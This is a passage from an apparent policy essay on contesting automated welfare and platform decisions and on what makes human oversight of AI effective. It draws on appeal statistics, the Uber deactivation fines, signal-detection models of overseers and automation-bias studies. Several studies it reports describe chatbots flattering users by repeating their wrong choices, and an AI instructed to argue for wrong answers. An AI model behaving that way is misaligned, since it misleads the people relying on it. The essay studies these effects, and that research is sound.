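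Confidence is the least obvious item on this list. In *Development of a General Legal Confidence Scale* (2019), Pleasence and Balmer measure it by asking people to imagine a serious legal dispute that gets steadily harder. At one point the other side refuses to compromise, and later it sends a barrister while the respondent has no lawyer. In the last situation, the respondent has a right to appeal a court judgment they consider unfair. At each stage, people rate how confident they are of reaching a fair outcome they would be happy with.

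A low score on a survey of confidence is difficult to interpret. Someone may underestimate her own abilities, which encouragement or a good adviser could correct. Or she may judge correctly that the other side has better lawyers and more time. Raising her confidence would then only lead her into a dispute she is likely to lose, unless somebody also changed the procedure. Because the survey cannot distinguish between these cases, an agency should be wary of treating low confidence as a defect in its claimants.

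### What appeal figures leave out

People rarely appeal denials by US health insurers. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans, often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported that these plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the decisions appealed. In the insurance marketplaces on HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the decisions appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

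The appeals don't show that about four in five Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. Some had doctors who knew that the treatment met the plan's rules, and people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. That would make unappealed denials correct more often than appealed ones. But the people who did not appeal include some who were too ill, confused or frightened to object, and their cases may have been just as strong.

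Appeals led to about 306,000 reversals, or 9.6 percent of all denials. If each reversal corrected an error and no other denials were wrong, the error rate for all denials was 9.6 percent. If the denials that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the rate was about 82 percent. Even the lower figure is uncertain. A plan may reverse a decision after receiving a document it didn't have the first time, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the information available. A plan may also wrongly reject an appeal.

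The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong. Suppose two benefit agencies each make 1,000 decisions against claimants, receive 100 appeals and uphold 80 of them. Of the 900 people at each agency who did not appeal, 9 at the first and 450 at the second had received a wrong decision. The first agency therefore made 89 errors and the second 530, although their appeal statistics are identical.

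An agency could find out which of the two it resembles by having independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. The reviewers would need to contact the people concerned, since a file may look correct when a fact like the claimant's back wages is missing from it. This costs money, but the sample can be small. If reviewers found errors in 50 of 100 unappealed cases, the agency could hardly attribute the result to an unlucky sample.

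Success rates can also mislead anyone trying to judge a reform. Suppose the second agency simplifies its procedure, and appeals rise from 100 to 300 while successful appeals rise from 80 to 150. The agency now corrects more errors, but the success rate has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, which looks as though the reform mainly encouraged weak appeals.

### Contesting decisions from the margins

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) used interviews to learn what stops people from contesting decisions. They spoke to 26 applicants for land deeds near Chennai, India, or affordable housing near Boston, and to officials, lawyers and others who help people apply. None of the services used algorithms, because the researchers wanted to identify the barriers that exist before governments introduce software to make these decisions.

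The applicants near Chennai were Irula, members of an Indigenous group that has long faced discrimination. Applying meant losing a day's wages, traveling to a distant office and paying for photocopies. Officials asked for bribes or claimed they had never received an application. Some women were reluctant to see officials alone because, unlike educated people, they couldn't "speak well or courageously". Applicants also had reason to fear retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election.

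Applicants to a housing authority near Boston had a formal right to appeal, but usually had only ten days to respond. The authority sent its letters by certified mail, and one staff member wondered whether people received them. One applicant had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she learned that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and the staff told her to reapply.

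In one case, the authority refused priority status to an immigrant from El Salvador. She did not want to appeal, because she felt grateful to be in the United States and did not want to cause trouble. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal and guided her through the process, and she won. Afterwards, she said she still didn't understand why the authority had refused her. She would have been judged incompetent to contest the decision if tested on her understanding, yet she was able to contest it with help. She also said that she wouldn't appeal again, so the help had not made her any readier to contest another decision.

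Helpers also knew what a decision-maker needed to hear. A tenant at risk of losing her housing might apologize and promise that the problem won't happen again. One lawyer said it is better to explain that she is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication. Another lawyer said that agencies are not supposed to require "magic language", but that they may fail to help people who don't use the right legal term.

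*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer a human reviewer to an algorithm because they expect to have more influence over a human. In the paper's online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. But some people can influence a reviewer far more easily than others. A hearing officer near Boston was confident that she decided on legal grounds alone, yet lawyers there coached their clients to answer concisely and avoid outbursts.

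Karusala and colleagues conclude that information is necessary but not sufficient, and that much depends on the people they call intermediaries. Their sample may exaggerate how much intermediaries matter, because a local organization that supports applicants introduced the researchers to the Irula villages, and lawyers and case managers helped recruit people near Boston. Applicants who manage alone or never found help were probably less likely to take part. The study is therefore better evidence of what intermediaries do than of how many people need them.

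### How far help can go

An adviser can take over most of the work of learning the rules and much of the work of complying with them. She knows which form to use and which proof the agency accepts, and may persuade the agency to extend a deadline. A union can pay for a lawsuit that one worker couldn't afford. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints free of charge, can usually ask to see the agency's file, so the claimant doesn't have to prove everything herself. But many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy.

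Even when help is available, the claimant has to find an adviser in time and either mention the back wages or give the adviser enough information to discover them. The housing authority near Boston included details of legal services with its denial letters, but people did not necessarily use them, and most of these services focused on people about to lose a home. The organization near Chennai instead went door to door, recording which families lacked documents. That approach reaches people who would never ask for help, but it is expensive and is easier in a village than in a city.

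Help can reach further when many people have the same complaint. In a recent example, Uber's software had deactivated the accounts of a group of French drivers, and the association PersonalData.IO helped them request the data Uber held about them. This case is separate from the court case over four drivers' accounts. The French human rights league (LDH) later submitted a complaint on behalf of 171 drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. PersonalData.IO's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019 and names the drivers' leader as Brahim Ben Ali. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the CNIL received it in 2020 and that LDH added to it in 2021.

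Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority took over the case. It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), Uber had made drivers' data very difficult to obtain and interpret. In July 2024, the authority fined Uber another 290 million euros for transferring data outside the European Union.

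The third decision concerned the deactivations themselves, which took place between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, which the GDPR prohibits in such cases, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. In August 2026, it fined the company 824,990,000 euros. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. No court has yet given a final ruling.

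Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which the software imposed when, for example, it classified a detour as an attempt to inflate the fare.

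The drivers did not have to work out how the software detected fraud or which country's authority was responsible. PersonalData.IO knew how to get data, LDH knew how to bring a complaint, and the Dutch authority had the power to investigate Uber. Together they made up for nearly everything an individual driver lacked, but they could not make the process fast. A driver whose account Uber deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for the decision, and the fine does not compensate him. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

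Collective complaints therefore suit a faulty system better than an urgent individual case, such as that of a tenant who needs her housing benefit this month and can't wait for a regulator. Collective complaints can stop a practice for everyone, including people who never learned that they had a right to object. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

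### Assistants that draft appeals

AI assistants are faster than collective complaints. In the United States, services such as Fight Health Insurance already draft appeals against insurers' refusals. A general-purpose chatbot can do much of the same work. The claimant can photograph the agency's letter, ask what it means, and get a draft objection in a few minutes at any time of day. She also doesn't have to admit to another person that she is in trouble, which makes objecting psychologically easier.

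How much an assistant helps depends on where she would otherwise have got stuck. It could supply the "magic language" that the lawyers near Boston described and ask whether she had received any unusual payments that month. It can't obtain a document her employer won't send, or help if the agency sent its letter to an old address. A case manager also spent time winning the Salvadoran applicant's trust and went through the appeal with her. An assistant would have had to persuade someone who didn't want to appeal and might never have opened it.

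A claimant who uses the assistant also needs to be able to notice errors in its draft. The assistant may cite a rule that doesn't exist or state a date she never gave it. She can easily check her own dates and wages, but she may not be able to check the law. An adviser who reviews drafts could handle more cases than one who writes every letter, and this may be the most sensible way to combine the assistant with human advice.

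Making appeals easier can also overwhelm the people who decide them. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that rising numbers of complaints, driven partly by AI, were stretching data protection authorities, according to PPC Land. Suppose an appeals office can decide 100 cases a week and receives 90. If AI assistants double the number to 180, the backlog grows by 80 cases a week. After ten weeks, 800 cases are waiting, and a new appellant waits eight weeks longer than before. A claimant whose benefit has stopped may lose her home in that time, even if her appeal is strong.

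The office should read the extra appeals before treating them as abuse, because it can't otherwise tell the weak ones from the good ones. Some will be weak, since writing an appeal no longer takes an evening, but others will come from people with good cases who used to stay silent. The office could hire more reviewers, or keep paying benefits until it has decided an appeal. It could also look for appeals with the same cause. If 60 claimants object in one month because the software counted their back wages as ordinary pay, the office can correct the rule and then search its records for everyone else the error affected, including those who never appealed.

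## What an overseer must be able to do

An appeal can restore the claimant's housing benefit only after she has gone without it. The caseworker could restart the payment without waiting for her to object. Whether he can depends on him, the agency and the people who designed the software.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have all four of the following: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

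*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the caseworker realizes that the claimant received back wages, and he wants to correct the mistake. His screen only lets him attach a comment, and nobody reads the comments, so her payment stays stopped. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this comment box a pseudo-option.

Experts can also lack the power to change how an algorithm is used. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades according to schools' past results, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *TechDispatch #2/2025* discusses the case in a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change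 how it applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Suppose the caseworker can restart any payment, but his screen shows only the words "income mismatch" and a monthly total. He can't tell the claimant from someone who has hidden a second job, so he leaves the flag in place. To avoid this mistake, he needs to see the dates on which she earned the money, but he doesn't need to know how the software works.

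*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A caseworker on his three hundredth flag of the day, for example, might confirm it without taking in the dates on the screen. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive.

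An overseer has *fitting intentions* if he wants to reduce risks and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected. Suppose the caseworker sees the mistake and could correct it in five minutes, but moves on because his manager judges him by the number of cases he closes. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. It would be unfair to blame this mainly on bad character. An agency can also discourage overrides less deliberately, for example by requiring a written report for each override but none for confirming a flag.

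Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, the caseworker with only a comment box is not responsible for the stopped payment, even if his name is on the file. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel when software restricts their choices. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, the software offered them six actions, four, two or only one.

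Participants with a single action made better decisions than the others because the software left them only the safe one. In the last situation, where every action led to a crash, they felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt less knowledgeable. They could have rejected the action, but they rarely did, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Professional overseers might react differently, since these participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake. But decisions improved only when participants had no meaningful choice left, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases.

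### What the caseworker cannot supply himself

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. A competent overseer is more likely to understand the situation, stay attentive and use any power he has well, but he may have none. They group the factors that help or hinder oversight by person, work environment and technical design. The table groups the factors for the caseworker in the same way.

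| Condition | Caseworker | Agency | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Knows how to restart a payment | Gives him authority to do so | Builds an override that takes effect |
| Epistemic access | Knows the benefit rules and the software's usual mistakes | Gives him the claimant's file and time to read it | Shows which data triggered the flag |
| Self-control | Comes to work fit to concentrate | Sets a manageable workload | Keeps the task from becoming monotonous |
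| Fitting intentions | Wants to correct mistakes | Does not reward speed over accuracy | Makes overriding as easy as confirming |

The EU's AI Act also divides these duties. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the developer of a high-risk system determines the oversight measures, and the organization that uses the system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

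Even experts struggle if the task is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 answers to university test questions, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to misjudge. To work this way, they needed someone to tell them where the system was weak and what their job was, which they could not have learned from knowing more psychology or computer science.

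Organizations often take such support for granted. The EDPS lists a dozen false assumptions about human oversight, and several amount to assuming that overseers already meet the four conditions. For example, organizations assume that overseers have the authority to decide, have a working way to override the system, know what to do, and are able to do it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better training would have removed only one of these obstacles.

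Software will hand unusual cases to a human only if someone has designed it to recognize them, though organizations may assume it will do so anyway. For a welfare system, one of the EDPS's examples of such a case is a conflict between income records and declared income, which is the claimant's situation. Organizations also assume that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system, but the EDPS recommends that they treat the system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

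### Dividing the work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into *monitoring* and *intervening*. To monitor well, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice the important part, and interpret it correctly. In the claimant's case, the dates of her wages must be on the screen, the caseworker must spot that they fall in the previous year, and he must know how the rules treat back wages. To intervene, he needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that solves the problem in time and at a reasonable cost.

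Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a *handover*, the overseer takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, so he has to understand the situation well enough to take over safely. *Error detection* is harder because the system continues to operate normally and he has to find the bad outputs himself. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which the human and the system together outperform either one alone. The overseer must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged. If the caseworker restarted every stopped payment, he would reverse the software's correct stops along with its wrongful ones, and the software would have no effect.

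Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, someone like the caseworker monitors individual decisions, so he needs to know the benefit rules and the software's typical mistakes. In the *systemic* layer, an analyst looks for patterns across many decisions. She might notice that flags increase in months when employers pay backdated raises, and have the developers correct the rule. She needs to understand statistics and the software but may never have handled a claim. In the *compliance* layer, an auditor or lawyer determines whether the agency is following the law, and needs the authority to demand evidence and suspend the system. Robodebt needed this last layer most because the scheme itself was unlawful, and a caseworker could have corrected every wrong debt that reached him without stopping it.

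One of the framework's worked examples is software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. The software transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, and less accurately still if the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager can hear that one recording is bad and assess that applicant herself. She would have trouble noticing that scores for a whole group have shifted, but a technician can see this on a dashboard. A compliance officer then judges whether the shift is unfair. The real-time overseer of an automated insulin pump, another of the examples, is usually the patient. He has to compare the device's readings with symptoms that an engineer can't feel, such as shakiness or sweating.

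Gaube and colleagues define overseers by role, so no single person needs all these competences. A person can fill several roles or share one with others, but someone has to fill each role, and the people in different roles have to communicate. If the caseworker corrects ten back-wage errors and tells nobody, the analyst may never find the rule that caused them. When two people share a role, each might also leave a problem to the other. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers.

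### When an overseer makes things worse

Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context. For error detection, we can derive a minimum from the requirement that the overseer reduce the number of errors.

Suppose the software has stopped a number of payments. Let *p* be the share of these stops that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong stops that the caseworker overrides, and *F* the share of right stops that he overrides. There are only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong stop corrects an error and overriding a right one creates an error. Per stopped payment, he corrects *pH* errors and creates (1 − *p*)*F*. If both kinds of error are equally bad, he reduces errors only if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

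*H*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the software stops 1,000 payments and 5 percent of the stops are wrong, it makes 50 errors. The caseworker overrides 60 percent of the wrong stops and 10 percent of the right ones. He corrects 30 errors and leaves 20, but he also overrides 95 of the 950 right stops, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 115. To reduce errors at this error rate, he would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong stop as a right one, and he is only 6 times as likely. The table shows the results for other software error rates if his performance stays the same.

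| Share of stops that are wrong | Errors without him | Errors with him | Ratio he must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 115 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 103 | 99 |

If 10 of every 1,000 stops are wrong, even a caseworker who catches all ten must override fewer than 10 of the 990 right ones to reduce the total number of errors. The more accurate the software is, the more accurate its overseer must therefore be. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the related irony that organizations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine.

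The EDPS warns against using human oversight as a safety net for bad software, and the first row supports that warning. The caseworker reduces 200 errors to 160, while software with a 5 percent error rate would make only 50 with nobody checking it.

The agency can also make the caseworker's task easier by choosing which cases he sees. Suppose a sorting tool picks out 100 of the 1,000 stops in the 5 percent example, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. His ratio of *H* to *F* now has to exceed only 2.3. With the same *H* and *F*, he corrects 18 errors and creates 7, so the total falls from 50 to 39. This is probably optimistic, since doubtful cases tend to be harder to judge. He also never sees the other 20 errors.

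So far, both kinds of error have counted equally. But a claimant may lose her home after a wrongful stop, while a wrongful restart costs the agency some money that it may be able to recover. If leaving a wrong stop in place does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one, the required ratio becomes (1 − *p*)/(*kp*). If *k* is 10 and 5 percent of stops are wrong, the caseworker needs a ratio above 1.9, so his ratio of 6 is enough. The harm falls from the equivalent of 500 wrongful restarts to 295, although the number of errors rises from 50 to 115. If only 1 percent of stops are wrong, he needs a ratio above 9.9, so he would still do more harm than good.

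An agency can change *k* through its procedures. If the caseworker phones the claimant before restarting a payment, an unfounded doubt wastes ten minutes instead of a month's benefit, so he can act on weaker suspicions. The call may also reveal the back wages, which he might never find in the file.

### Skill and suspicion

A caseworker can override more wrong stops because he has become better at recognizing them or merely because he has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made from uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

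This analysis assumes that each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of doubt. Wrong stops raise more doubt on average, but some right stops look dubious and some wrong ones look fine. *Sensitivity* measures how well his doubts separate the wrong stops from the right ones. *Response bias* describes how much doubt he needs before he overrides. The usual measures are *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) for sensitivity and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)] for response bias, where *Z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the caseworker, *Z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *Z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.5 and *c* about 0.5. If he needed less doubt to override, *c* would fall and both *H* and *F* would rise, while *d′* stayed the same.

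If he keeps the same sensitivity but becomes more cautious, overriding only 1 percent of right stops, he will catch about 21 percent of the wrong ones on the theory's standard assumptions. In the 5 percent example, where both kinds of error count equally, this leaves about 49 errors, compared with 50 without him. The best possible threshold leaves about 47. Caution therefore gets him over the minimum, but even at the best threshold the agency would be paying him to review 1,000 files to remove about three errors. To achieve much more, he needs greater sensitivity, which could come from knowing the rules better or from a screen that shows the dates.

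But if a wrongful stop is ten times as harmful as a wrongful restart, his original threshold is almost exactly the best one for his sensitivity. Whether he is too suspicious depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a policy question the agency should not leave to him.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the same theory in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to design tests of how well people check AI-generated work. They point out that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards being suspicious of everything. A fair test must therefore also include plenty of correct outputs and count how many the person rejects.

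The design of the software can also shift a person's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to conclude that the theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result may not carry over to caseworkers. Still, it suggests that an agency should measure both *H* and *F* again after redesigning the screen, even if overall accuracy has not changed.

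Measuring them is difficult because the agency has to know which stops were wrong. If 1 percent are wrong and the caseworker reviews 300 a month, he will see about three errors, too few to estimate *H*. The EDPS describes a partial solution from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screeners whether they caught them. An agency could similarly plant files with known errors, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a general dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests of how people actually perform, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many contexts.

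Testing the caseworker once would not be enough either. Suppose he passes in January, when 20 percent of stops are wrong and he reduces 200 errors to 160. In March the developers correct the back-wages rule, and the share of wrong stops falls to 5 percent. If he goes on working exactly as before, he will more than double the software's errors. The competence he needs depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm each mistake does and what his screen shows him. The agency can therefore set a meaningful minimum only for a person working with a particular system, and has to reconsider it whenever that system changes.

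## Whether training produces competent overseers

If the benefit agency discovers that its caseworker creates more errors than he corrects, it will probably send him on a course, which is cheap and leaves the software and caseload unchanged. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), Xie and Cullen argue that current rules assume people can oversee AI but offer no way to develop the ability, and that education is the most durable way to build it. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on whether education works.

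The course could teach him how AI systems in general work and fail, teach him more benefit law, or have him practice finding the errors that this particular software makes. Researchers have tested each kind of knowledge, mostly with doctors and students, and the results differ a good deal.

### Expertise in the subject

The best-known experiment on expertise, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but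 less than half when it was wrong. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers only simulated the AI, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product. The gap also combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids the second problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. The table shows how often readers at each level of experience rated a mammogram correctly, and how often they rated the false-alarm brain scans as unremarkable.

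| Experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected people in both studies, but the most experienced showed no drop at all only in the brain-scan study, and that result rests on 30 readings. An AI that misses something may be more dangerous than one that raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at the cancer cases less, which gave their expertise less chance to help.

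This is a good reason for the caseworker to know benefit law thoroughly. But the protection came with experience, which was not randomly assigned among the radiologists, so experience may not be what protected them. Even if it was, a three-day course on the rules may not have the same effect as ten years of applying them.

### General knowledge of AI

Courses in AI literacy usually explain how AI systems work, where they fail and how to question their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course of this kind. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on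 average, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger, about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only around 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors safe from bad advice. It does not show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

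In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read either a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, or a brief introduction without this material. The students then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong. Those who had read the full text accepted 49 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 percent of the correct recommendations, compared with 19 percent in the other group.

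The text seems to have made students more suspicious of the recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Untrained students were 2.3 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, while trained students were only 1.4 times as likely. An agency whose software is mostly right could make more errors after a course like this. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the students spent only about four minutes on the text.

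Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments that had better results. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced people's reliance on its wrong advice. The warning may have helped because people learned from it when to be suspicious. A similar warning for the caseworker would be "This software misreads back wages", which takes a few seconds to read.

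Training can also change how people use an AI without improving their decisions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with a chatbot, and then submitted a final version. Everyone watched a short introduction to AI literacy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing prompts, while 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism and evidence.

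After the specialized lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a participant's wrong choices in the same positions (an odds ratio of 0.26, where 1 would mean no effect). But it repeated wrong choices somewhere in its ranking as often as before, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. A chatbot could similarly repeat a caseworker's own suspicion as advice when he asks it whether a claim looks fraudulent.

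Knowledge of AI may make people overrate themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. An agency therefore shouldn't rely on trained caseworkers' own opinions of how well they check the software.

### Practice and feedback

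The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils, most of them aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models fail, predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with an AI's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out important information.

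Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 percent among the other pupils. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, so the workshop pupils had not become suspicious of everything. When they did use a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Their answers to the science problems were also modestly better. But the school assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to the workshop, and two days is a short time, so the pupils may have returned to their old habits by the following month.

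Practice is of limited use if people never learn whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). American undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the experiment most relevant to oversight, the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some students, and in none of them with others. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and instructed the AI to argue for the wrong answer.

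Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion. Of these, 67 percent gave up their correct answer to the fifth question if the AI had been right in the first four discussions, and 21 percent did so if it had been wrong in all four. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These students did not learn to trust the AI less after four discussions in which it was always wrong.

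But the feedback taught students how far to trust this AI, not how to find its errors. When the AI had a good record, students who had received feedback did worse on the last question than students who had received none. A caseworker who learns that the software was right about his last 200 cases is in the same position. The first ten mammograms may have had a similar effect on the radiologists. Even repeated errors don't always make people cautious. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61 percent of students adopted the AI's answer to a question they were unsure about, although they knew the AI had just been wrong four times in a row.

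The caseworker would probably learn more from a set of old files that includes plenty of known errors, with an explanation after each. He could then learn what a back-wage error looks like, not just how often the software is wrong. None of these experiments tested that kind of practice on a system that is usually right, so this recommendation is inferred from what the other methods lacked.

### Pay, time and fear

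Someone who can recognize a bad recommendation may still follow it. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, shows how this can happen. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make twelve choices each between two applicants for a job or loan. Some chose alone, while others had help from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favored men and Germans.

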